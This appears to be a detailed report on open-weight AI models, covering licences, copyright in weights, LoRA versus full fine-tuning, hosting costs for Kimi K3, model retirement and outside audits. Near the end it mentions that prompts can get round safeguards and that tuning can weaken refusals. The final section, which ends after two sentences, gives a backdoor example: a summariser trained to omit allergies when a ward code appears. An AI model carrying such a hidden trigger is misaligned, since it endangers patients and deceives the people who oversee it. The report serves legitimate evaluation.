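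A fine-tuned model can have a stricter licence than the model it was built from. MiniMax tuned its Music 3 model from Qwen3-8B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, Music 3 has a community licence that requires companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get written authorisation. Comfy, which sells such authorisations, adds that people often think the Apache notice in the licence file covers Music 3. Apache 2.0 allows the stricter licence because it lets people put their own changes under different terms. Anyone who doesn't need MiniMax's changes can still use the original Qwen model freely.

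A LoRA adapter file contains only the numbers added to the original model, so it is debatable whether it is a derivative work of that model. But it can't be used without the original weights. If a hospital gives its adapter to a neighbouring clinic, the clinic needs permission from the hospital for the adapter and from the developer for the model. If the hospital merges the adapter into the weights first, the file it shares also contains the developer's material, and the developer's licence conditions clearly apply.

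A model trained only on another model's outputs contains none of the original weights. K3's licence has no specific rule against training on K3's outputs, although Duan's question about derivative works is still open. Llama 3's licence forbids using Llama 3's outputs to improve other language models.

### How terms get lost

A model can pass from its developer to someone who tunes it, then to a host, then to a company that builds a product, and each recipient may drop the notice or replace the licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application had a permissive licence. A buyer should therefore not rely on an application's licence to learn the terms of the model inside it. The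 figure comes from comparing declared licences, so it does not show how many projects did something the model's terms forbid.

Companies may fail to keep even a simple licence notice. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* accuses the Japanese company Rakuten of breaching the MIT licence by deleting the licence file from DeepSeek V3 in March 2026. Brand and Lambert note that V3 originally had a custom licence, so whether Rakuten breached the MIT licence depends on which release it used.

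Software can catch some of these problems. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, lists Kimi K2's modified MIT licence as a separate entry, so a tool that matches the whole text can distinguish it from the ordinary MIT licence. A hurried reader might miss the difference because the display rule comes at the end.

The best-known case involves Cursor, which makes coding tools. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2, and reports soon followed that it was built on Kimi K2.5. K2.5's licence required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November, or over $80 million a month. Under the public licence alone, Cursor would have had to display the name.

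Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach. In a statement quoted by Willison, it congratulated the company and said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so the case is weak evidence that Cursor broke the rules. A missing label also tells customers little. They could not see from the public licence whether Cursor had permission to leave the name out, and they had to rely on news reports to learn where the model came from. K3's licence now exempts use through certified partners from the display rule, so a company using K3 that way could omit the name without breaching the licence.

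### Can developers enforce limits on weights?

Licence conditions are strongest when the developer owns a right that people would infringe without the licence. For software that right is copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by AI, a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author. People write the training program, but an algorithm sets the weights, and no engineer chooses individual values to express something. Developers can argue that engineers make creative choices when they select the data, design the architecture and repeatedly adjust the training, as a photographer does before taking a picture. But a photographer's choices are usually visible in the photograph, while most training choices aim to improve the model's scores, and copyright does not protect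 effort or usefulness.

European law has a separate right for databases, which protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting their contents. The European Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating the contents does not count. Training creates the weights, so this right may not cover them either. Trade-secret law gives little protection once anyone can download the weights.

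If copyright applies to model weights, a developer can sue anyone who copies them in breach of a condition, including someone who got them from a third party. An American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. If copyright does not apply, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another American court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings that it assumed copyright did not protect, but the user had to accept the terms on screen. Someone who downloads weights from a copy on another website may never have accepted any terms.

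Meta's Llama licence is written as an agreement and treats using the model as acceptance. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 follows the MIT pattern, granting permission "subject to the following conditions". It has no wording about acceptance and doesn't specify a governing law. Moonshot's limits may therefore depend more on copyright than Meta's. Moonshot's licence also covers the accompanying code, which copyright does protect, but outsiders can write their own deployment code.

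A hospital would be unwise to choose a model assuming that its licence is unenforceable. It could have to pay for the lawsuit that settles the question, and its customers or insurers may require it to respect licences. Doubt about enforceability is more relevant to judging how well a restriction will work, because the people most willing to ignore the restriction are also the hardest to bind by contract.

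### Do weights contain copies of other people's work?

A developer can give permission only for what it has the right to license. If weights contain copies of songs, articles or photographs, the developer's licence doesn't cover them. Courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether weights contain such copies within a week in November 2025.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but rejected the claim because the weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had. In December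 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over many numbers. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover such copies. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

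The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that the model could return particular texts, while the London court worked from the finding that Stable Diffusion stored no pictures, and the two courts applied different legal tests. The Munich approach is more troubling for people who download models. If the weights contain song lyrics, everyone who copies the weights also copies the lyrics, including a German hospital that puts the model on its server. The hospital's risk of being sued is probably small, but a company that sells the model to others is a likelier target. The licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next disclaim any warranty that the model does not infringe other people's rights. The MIT licence does too, so choosing a permissive licence does not solve this problem.

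### Are the restrictions justified?

Developers restrict hosts mainly because hosting is where the money is made. A leading model is expensive to train, and under an MIT licence a cloud company can sell access to it without paying the developer. It may even undercut the developer's own service. Outlook Business reports that cloud providers are the main route to business customers for companies like Moonshot, and that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines. Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing agreements with large American technology companies and has reportedly signed some with smaller cloud platforms. In July 2026 the Chinese company Chinasoft International said it had such an agreement. If these payments allow Moonshot to keep releasing weights, restricting hosts is a reasonable trade-off, because most users would be worse off if the company kept its next model to itself.

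The best reply is that the restrictions can still affect users they seem to spare. Most hospitals cannot run the largest models and need a host. Even if a hospital needs no permission itself, every host it can use may need it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* argues that the main benefits of downloadable weights at this size come from hosts competing on price and privacy, including hosts that keep no customer data. A licence that lets the developer choose the hosts weakens that competition. The newsletter Interconnected calls K3's $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Either similar costs or agreements with Moonshot could explain the matching prices.

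Custom licences also take users longer to review. A company can approve MIT once and use the approval for hundreds of models, but it has to read each new licence separately and may need a lawyer to interpret an undefined word such as "affiliates". Brand and Lambert see this uncertainty as a barrier to adoption, especially when users have many other models to choose from.

Developers also defend restrictions as a way to limit misuse. A list of prohibited uses gives the developer grounds to act against a company that openly breaks it, and gives a host a reason to close a customer's account. It does little against someone who downloads the weights and works in private. According to noze, GLM-5.3 did more than three times as well as its predecessor at exploiting software flaws, yet its security review applies only to hosting groups with more than $10 billion in revenue. The review could lead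 the largest hosts to monitor their customers better, but a criminal can download the same weights without any review.

The financial argument is therefore much stronger than the safety argument, but it supports only some of the restrictions. Charging companies that sell access to K3 would pay for training. That purpose doesn't require an agreement from a company that sells access to a different model and wants K3 for one small feature. A threshold based on revenue from hosting K3 would raise money from the same hosts and be easier for everyone else to understand, though Moonshot would have to trust the hosts' accounts or audit them.

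## Changing, running and keeping a model

A licence may allow a hospital to change and run a model, but the hospital also needs the weights, suitable machines and people who can operate them. A hosting provider can do most of the work, but it then decides which changes customers can make and how long the model stays available.

### What each kind of access lets a user change

Agrawal and Mayer match tuning methods to their four types of access. The table below updates their gray-box column, because some hosts now offer full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

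| Method | What it changes | Downloaded weights | Gray-box service | Black-box service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full fine-tuning** | Every weight | Yes | On some services, for some open-weight models | No |
| **Adapters, such as LoRA** | A small set of added weights | Yes | Usually | No |
| **Reinforcement learning** | The weights or an adapter | Yes | On some services | No |
| **Soft prompts** | Vectors placed before the input | Yes | If the API accepts vectors | No |
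| **Textual prompts** | The wording of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning, the hospital supplies a good summary for each note, and training makes the model more likely to write it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several summaries of the same note, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The hospital could, for example, give points for each allergy in the note that the summary mentions. Reinforcement learning helps when good work is easier to recognise than to write out thousands of times.

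### How close adapters come to full fine-tuning

The size of a LoRA adapter depends on its rank, r, which is the width of the two small grids it trains, B and A. The earlier example used rank 8 for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. For a grid of that size, B and A together hold 8,192 × r numbers.

| Rank | Trained numbers | Share of the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| **16** | 131,072 | 0.8% |
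| **32** | 262,144 | 1.6% |
| **256** | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| **Full fine-tuning** | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Every number in B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The rank limits how complicated the change can become. At rank 16, the change to the grid is a sum of 16 patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the most detailed recent comparison, tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 against full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in every case. On one public dataset for following instructions and another for reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached about the same final error. Low-rank adapters kept up until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly.

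In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little the model has to learn. The company trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gave 320,000 scores. If each score carries one bit of information, the roughly 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 are more than enough to store it all.

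LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter, and sometimes when each training step used many examples. It also did worse when the adapter covered only the attention layers, which relate words to one another. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the rate they used for full fine-tuning and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

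As a rough rule, the primer also suggests choosing a rank high enough that the adapter holds at least as many numbers as there are tokens (the units into which a model splits text) in the answers it has to learn. For a hospital with 3,000 summaries of 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 million numbers. Even rank 1 would be enough on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, and rank 32, the default on Thinking Machines' tuning service, would provide nearly 90 million.

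Thinking Machines sells a service that offers only LoRA, so it benefits from this result. But others can check it using Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which gives instructions for reproducing the experiments and reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Baseten (2025), a hosting company, ran a test closer to the hospital's task by having models write up clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

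Academic results are more mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weights with very different mathematical structures, and its subtitle calls their equivalence an "illusion". *LoFT* (Tastan) presents a method that substantially narrows the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning, which implies that ordinary LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning in those tests. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because two models can score equally well on one task while their weights differ. An adapter will probably be enough for summarising notes. However, equal scores on summaries don't show that the tuned model has kept its other abilities, so the hospital should test any that it relies on.

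### Tuning a model on someone else's machines

Tuning services differ in how much control they give customers, but it matters more whether customers can export the tuned weights. If they can, they can move to another host. Otherwise, they lose their work when the service ends.

Customers of Thinking Machines' *Tinker* write the training program and run it on an ordinary computer, while the service does the heavy calculation. One command sends examples and a measure of error to the service, which works out how each adapter weight should change. Another applies the changes, and a third generates text from the tuned model. Customers can therefore train a model with a new way of scoring summaries without owning specialised chips.

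Tinker customers can download their adapters if they save them in the right form. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*, the download command accepts training checkpoints and files saved for external use, but not checkpoints saved only for generating text on Tinker. Downloading a training checkpoint also starts a session on the original model, so the download may fail once Tinker has retired that model. It is therefore safer to download an adapter as soon as training ends.

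Google's cloud service lets customers tune open-weight models by LoRA, full fine-tuning or both, depending on the model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both methods for Llama 3.3 70B but only LoRA for the Gemma 4 models. The service saves the tuned weights to the customer's storage folder, and the customer can run them anywhere. For most of the models, a training example can contain at most 8,192 tokens, which is enough for a discharge note but perhaps not for a patient's full history.

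Amazon's Bedrock service tunes both open-weight and closed models. Customers can use reinforcement learning on models such as Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, according to an AWS announcement of February 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta but describes no way to export the tuned model. Before uploading any notes, a buyer should get a written answer on whether export is possible, even when the original model is open-weight.

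OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning service. It stopped accepting new tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers will not be able to start new tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. They can use their existing tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. An exported adapter would be useless to them without OpenAI's closed weights.

| Service | Methods | Can the customer take the tuned weights away? |
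|---|---|---|
| **Tinker** | LoRA, including for reinforcement learning | Yes, as an adapter for a public model |
| **Google Cloud, open models** | LoRA or full fine-tuning, depending on the model | Yes |
| **Amazon Bedrock** | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Ask before tuning |
| **OpenAI** | Self-serve tuning, closing in January 2027 | No |

A gray-box model can become a black-box model when its provider withdraws the tuning service. A hospital that can export its weights depends much less on the provider, though an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. The hospital can more easily reuse its notes, reference summaries and test cases, because it can tune a different model with them.

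### Tuning a black-box model through prompts

When hospitals tune a black-box model together, each one tests changes to a shared prompt on its own notes, and a server merges the results. Agrawal and Mayer describe several methods, which differ mainly in how they search for a better prompt.

FedBPT treats the prompt as a series of numbers. It changes them slightly, queries the model again and estimates from the scores which changes improve the prompt. This requires an API that accepts vectors, so it cannot work on a model that takes only text. FedOne searches for better wording, one block of the prompt at a time. FedTextGrad uses a language model to generate criticisms of the prompt and suggested improvements, and the server combines the hospitals' prompts by summarising them.

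All of these methods need many queries, which cost money, and the prompt has to contain everything the hospitals want to teach the model. Agrawal and Mayer also object that ordinary language is too ambiguous to be a good way to program a computer. Unlike an adapter, though, a textual prompt has the practical advantage that the hospitals can try it on any other model, although it may not work as well there.

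### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Two bytes per weight is common. Storing weights in one byte or half a byte (quantisation) saves memory but can make the model less accurate.

| Model | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion weights** | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 98 GB |
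| **27 billion weights** | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 378 GB |
| **Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights** | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 39,200 GB |

Full fine-tuning takes much more memory because the computer stores several numbers for each weight. The last column assumes 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, four for the latest correction to it, and eight for two running averages of past corrections. The table leaves out the memory needed for the text in progress, which grows with the length of the notes and the number of simultaneous users.

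Tuning an adapter takes far less memory, because the extra numbers are needed only for the adapter's own weights. The QLoRA method also compresses the original model to half a byte per weight during tuning. Agrawal and Mayer cite estimates of about 5 GB and under 12 GB for tuning a 7-billion-weight model this way, and about 21 GB for a 33-billion-weight model. A hospital could therefore tune a 27-billion-weight model on a single good graphics card.

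Kimi K3 needs much larger machines. Interconnected puts the download at 1,560 GB. This is far below the table's 5,600 GB because Moonshot used weights of about half a byte each in the later stages of training. It is somewhat above the table's 1,400 GB, probably because of scaling factors and parts stored more precisely.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. According to NVIDIA (2026), it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different sub-networks.

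NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, so six of them could hold K3's weights with little room to spare. DigitalOcean notes that cloud companies generally rent such chips singly or in groups of eight, so the practical minimum is eight. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB of working memory. *Kimi K3 Self-Hosting vs API in 2026* (Maren, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient large-scale use.

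### What Kimi K3 costs to rent and to use through an API

Suppose each summary takes 4,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, which Moonshot bills as output. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The input then costs 1.2 cents and the output 2.25 cents, so each summary costs 3.45 cents.

The alternative is to rent eight B300s around the clock, or about 730 hours a month. In October 2026, Thunder Compute found list prices from $7.10 per chip per hour at Modal to $17.80 at AWS. At those prices, eight chips cost about $41,500 a month at Modal and $104,000 at AWS.

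| Summaries per month | Moonshot's API | Eight chips at Modal | Eight chips at AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20,000** | $690 | $41,500 | $104,000 |
| **3,000,000** | $103,500 | $41,500 | $104,000 |
| **Break-even** | | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |

At 20,000 summaries a month, which would be plenty for most hospitals, renting costs 60 times as much as the API even at the lower price. At 3 million, renting from Modal costs less than half as much as the API, while renting from AWS costs about the same.

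The chips also have to be fast enough to handle the work. In *It's Time to Deploy*, Kummer describes a day of tests on eight B300s at Modal in July 2026. At full load, they could write 5,240 tokens per second or read 21,500 new ones. At those speeds, 1.2 million summaries a month would use about 22% of the chips' capacity and 3 million about 54%, if the notes arrived evenly day and night. If the notes for all 3 million arrived only during working hours, 50 hours a week, the hospital would need at least two sets of chips.

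Kummer similarly put the break-even point at 20% to 24% of capacity, depending on the mix of input and output. Kummer's test runs used so little of the capacity that they cost about 14 times as much per token as the API. Kummer's company advises businesses on this kind of project, but the arithmetic is easy to check against the public prices.

Two discounts make the API harder to beat on price. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, which helps customers who send the same long document or instructions repeatedly. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* also lists batch processing, for work that can wait, at 60% of the standard price. The batch discount would raise the break-even at Modal to about 2 million summaries. The batch price is often the fair comparison, because Kummer advises feeding rented chips from a queue to keep them busy, and work that can wait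 in a queue usually qualifies for the discount.

Renting the chips for only part of the day lowers the bill more than any discount. Modal bills by the second, and Kummer reduced the cost of loading K3 to about $20. A hospital that loaded the model every night would spend $600 a month on loading. At full speed, its 20,000 summaries would need less than three hours of computing a month, or another $150. The total, about $750, is close to the API price, and the hospital would control the software that processed its notes. This is a best case because a short nightly run would not always reach full speed. Doctors would also have to wait until morning for their summaries.

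Reserving chips for longer also lowers the cost. In July, Kummer found prices as low as $3.27 per chip per hour for a three-year reservation, which would lower the break-even point to about 550,000 summaries a month. But the hospital would have to keep paying for those chips even if a better model needed different ones. None of these figures includes staff or a second set of chips in case the first fails.

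A smaller model avoids most of this expense. A model with 27 billion weights fits on one older chip such as an H100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026, or about $1,170 a month, for the group of chips that includes the H100. The hospital should first test whether such a model summarises its notes well enough.

### Retired models and closed accounts

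Providers regularly retire hosted models. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It gave customers six months' notice and recommends a newer model, but a hospital that has checked GPT-5's summaries will have to check the newer model's too.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, together with the original model. The last customers still able to start new tuning jobs with OpenAI will lose that ability eight days earlier, so they cannot simply repeat the work on a newer OpenAI model through the same service. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the GPT-4.1 shutdown, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. In some cases, it may sell customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

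Hosts also retire open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists 20 that were due to leave Tinker on 12 June 2026, including all the Llama models it lists. Thinking Machines recommends replacing Llama 3.3 70B with a Qwen model, for which a customer would have to train a new adapter. It also advises customers not to build "hard dependencies on any specific model". Doubleword, another host, shut down its copy of Inkling on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the model's release.

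The developer of an open-weight model may also stop serving it. Moonshot AI closed its K2 models to new users on 31 October 2026 and plans to retire them all by the end of December. Anyone who saved the weights can keep running the models, and other hosts may still offer them. GPT-5's customers don't have these options because OpenAI never released the model's weights.

A provider can also turn customers away while the model is still available. Interconnected reports that Moonshot paused new sign-ups after K3's launch because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Customers may also lose access because of sanctions or a change in the countries a provider serves. A hospital with the weights on its own machines can keep using the model in all these cases. If it rents machines instead, the cloud company could close its account, but the hospital could move the weights to another cloud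 company.

Owning the weights does not protect a hospital from higher rental prices for chips. Sarı found that the median hourly price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of the increase may come from more expensive chips joining the listings, such as the B300, which was not available at the start. Older chips became only slightly more expensive or got cheaper, so users of small models, which can run on them, face less risk. Large groups of chips may also be hard to rent at any price, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

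### Government limits on Chinese models

American officials and policy experts have discussed several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models. K3's licence could make such restrictions easier to impose, according to Interconnected. Before K3, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban this, because downloading a model might count as an exempt transfer of information.

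Most hosts of K3 need a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which gives the US government something more definite to regulate. The Department of Commerce can block certain transactions with companies linked to foreign adversaries. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would forbid Americans from doing business with it. Both options were still under debate in July 2026, when Interconnected published its analysis.

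Sanctions on Moonshot would affect the hospital differently depending on how it used K3. If it used the model through an American host, the host might have to stop offering it, and the hospital would then lose access even though it had never dealt with Moonshot. If the hospital ran a saved copy for its own staff, it would have no commercial agreement to cancel and would probably be in a better legal position. But a sanctions order could also cover use of the model, so a lawyer would have to read it.

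The government could also restrict the use of Chinese models directly. If it banned them from work under federal contracts, for example, a hospital with a saved copy of K3 could not lawfully use it for that work. An American hospital that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to test a non-Chinese alternative before it needs one.

### What a saved copy protects against

| Event | Does a saved copy of the weights help? | What can still go wrong |
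|---|---|---|
| **The provider retires the model** | Yes | The user needs machines and working software |
| **The provider changes the model without notice** | Yes | The user's own software updates can change the results |
| **The provider raises its price** | Yes | Rental prices can rise too |
| **The provider closes an account or leaves a country** | Yes | A cloud company can also close an account |
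| **Chips are scarce** | Only if the user owns enough of them | Broken machines may be hard to replace |
| **A government forbids dealings with the developer** | Probably, for internal use | The order may cover use of the model too |
| **A government forbids use of the model** | No | The user has to switch models |
| **Someone finds a serious flaw in the model** | No | The user has to find a fix or switch models |

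A hospital that keeps a copy of the weights should also save the tokenizer, the deployment code, the licence and the exact version of the software that runs the model, then try loading the model from the saved files. Otherwise, it may find years later that the software in use by then no longer supports the format.

A saved model also becomes outdated. It has no information about drugs approved after its training, and newer models may do the same work better or more cheaply. The hospital can supply new facts through document search, but it should still compare its model with newer ones from time to time. Having the weights lets the hospital choose when to switch.

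### The duties of running a model

Agrawal and Mayer note that greater control over a model brings more responsibility. On a hosted service, the provider maintains the machines, updates the software and watches for misuse. A hospital that runs the weights itself has to do this work or pay someone else to do it.

The software that runs the model, the operating system and the connected document search all need security updates. If someone discovers a prompt that makes the model reveal confidential text, the hospital has to block such prompts, retrain the model or install a new version.

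A mistake in the settings can also lower the quality of a model's answers without causing an error message. Kummer's company asked K3 to find warning signs in financial filings and return them in JSON, a structured data format. K3 found 42% of the warning signs on the reference list with the basic settings and 61% with the settings Moonshot recommends, close to the 64% it found through Moonshot's own API.

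K3 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it had to skip this step because the software forced every token to be part of a valid JSON document. The recommended settings apply that rule only to the final answer. With these settings, the model's output grew from about 180 tokens per request to about 1,500, although they also changed how the software stored text in progress, so the test did not completely isolate the cause. A hospital can catch such a problem by running the same test notes on its own machines and, if the notes are artificial or public, through the developer's API, then comparing the results.

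Safeguards are another duty. NVIDIA, which offers K3 for trial use, makes users responsible for the model's inputs and outputs and for adding safety mechanisms before deployment. For a summarising tool, these could include limits on who can use it, a check that every dose in the summary also appears in the note, and a rule that a doctor approves the text. Agrawal and Mayer point out that simple prompts can often get around providers' safeguards. But a provider may notice an attack on one customer and protect the others, while a hospital running its own model sees only the attacks on itself.

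The hospital should retest the model after each round of tuning. Tuning can change the weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests, as well as those that help it summarise, so the original safety tests may no longer apply. A useful test set would include ordinary notes, rare conditions, notes with missing information, and requests the model should refuse. The hospital should keep the test set out of the training data and run it on both the original and the tuned model. It should repeat the tests after changing the software, the number format or the chips.

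Adapters make these comparisons easier because the original weights stay unchanged. If the model leaves out allergies with a new adapter, the hospital can go back to the original model or an earlier adapter. After full fine-tuning, it can go back only if it has kept a complete copy of the earlier weights.

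## What outsiders can check, and who answers for the model

Suppose one of the hospital's summaries leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The patient's lawyer or a regulator may want to know where the mistake came from, whether the model's good test scores were a reliable guide to its performance, and whether the host was running the model it advertised. Answering these questions requires different parts of a release, and some cannot be answered with certainty even when the developer has published everything.

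| Question | What an outsider needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Where did this output come from?** | All the training data | Whether the matching text caused the output |
| **Was the test in the training data?** | All the training data and the test questions | Whether the data contain reworded copies |
| **Can others reproduce the result?** | Weights, deployment code, test code and settings; to repeat the training, also the training code and data | Small differences between machines |
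| **Does the model hide unwanted behaviour?** | Weights, and preferably the post-training data | Whether the search missed something |
| **Is the host running the advertised model?** | A reference copy of the weights, or the host's cooperation | Whether a difference is deliberate |

### Where did this output come from?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of a model's training data for passages from its answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of Ai2's fully open models, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

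Reading all of this for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index its developers prepare in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Passages that begin with the same words are next to each other, as in a dictionary, so a computer can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

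The tool finds the longest run of text starting from each word of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It scores the remaining runs by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens, so long runs of rare words get the lowest scores and count as the most distinctive. It keeps the most distinctive runs, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, which comes to 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely their wording fits the question and the whole answer. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

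A match shows that the model's training included the passage. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the passage caused the answer or that the answer is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, which includes the matching run "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The model could have learned to write that from any of several documents, or from many similar sentences about other singers. Likewise, if a summary wrongly stated that a patient had no known allergies, the hospital would probably find that phrase throughout the training data but still not know why the model used it for this patient.

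Showing what caused an answer requires an experiment, such as changing the training data and retraining the model. Researchers can also estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues think the usual method requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Finding no match also proves little, because the tool finds only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but in longer ones each new name interrupted the match. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source first.

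Even with these limits, the tool can give an investigator somewhere to start. If a model keeps recommending an outdated dose, for example, the matching documents may be old editions of one handbook. Outsiders cannot do this for DeepSeek R1 or Mistral-7B, because their training data are not public.

### Was the test in the training data?

A high test score means little if the model was trained on the answers. Developers rarely provide enough information to rule this out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

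Liu and colleagues show what outsiders can find when they have a model's training data. OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. One step was to calculate the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. Using their tool, the researchers found that calculation, word for word, in OLMo's post-training data.

OLMo could have copied this step from its training data, so its correct answer is weaker evidence that it can do the arithmetic itself. The match doesn't show that OLMo had seen the contest problem, since the same calculation appears in many textbooks. The matching text was in the post-training data, so someone with only the web text could have missed it.

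Outsiders with the full training data can also correct a score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and a search finds 200 of the questions in its training data. If the model got 190 of those 200 right, it got 610 of the other 800 right, or 76%. That is a fairer estimate than 80%, although the 200 questions may also have been easier. An exact search would miss translated or reworded questions, so the true figure could be lower still.

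Outsiders who have only the weights can check only indirectly whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. A model that can complete an exam question from its first few words has probably seen it, but it may also have learned from questions it can't complete. A hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing models on its own notes, as long as it has never published them or sent them to a company that trains on customers' data.

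### Can others reproduce the result?

The hospital needs the same weights, software, settings and random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) to get the same summary of the same note twice. Even then, two kinds of chip may round numbers differently, which can change a word in the summary.

Wan and colleagues count a published test score as reproducible only if the developer has released both the code and the exact prompts. They found that companies report many tests but often give too little detail for others to repeat them. Releasing the weights doesn't solve this, because outsiders who get a different score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or used a different prompt.

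Almost no outsider can afford to repeat the whole training of a large model, even with the code and data. But researchers can use published code and data to repeat one stage, such as post-training, or to train a much smaller model in the same way.

Results from hosted models are the hardest to reproduce, because researchers may not know which model they used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. It found that 187 academic papers had used a total of 17 such services. Four of the services have since closed, so the experiments that used them can no longer be repeated in the same way.

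Zhang and colleagues tested three of the reseller services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A hospital that relied on a paper using such a service could reject a good model or trust a safety result that came from a different model.

### Does the model hide unwanted behaviour?

A model can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave in rare circumstances. For example, someone could train a summariser to leave out allergies whenever a note contains a particular ward code.

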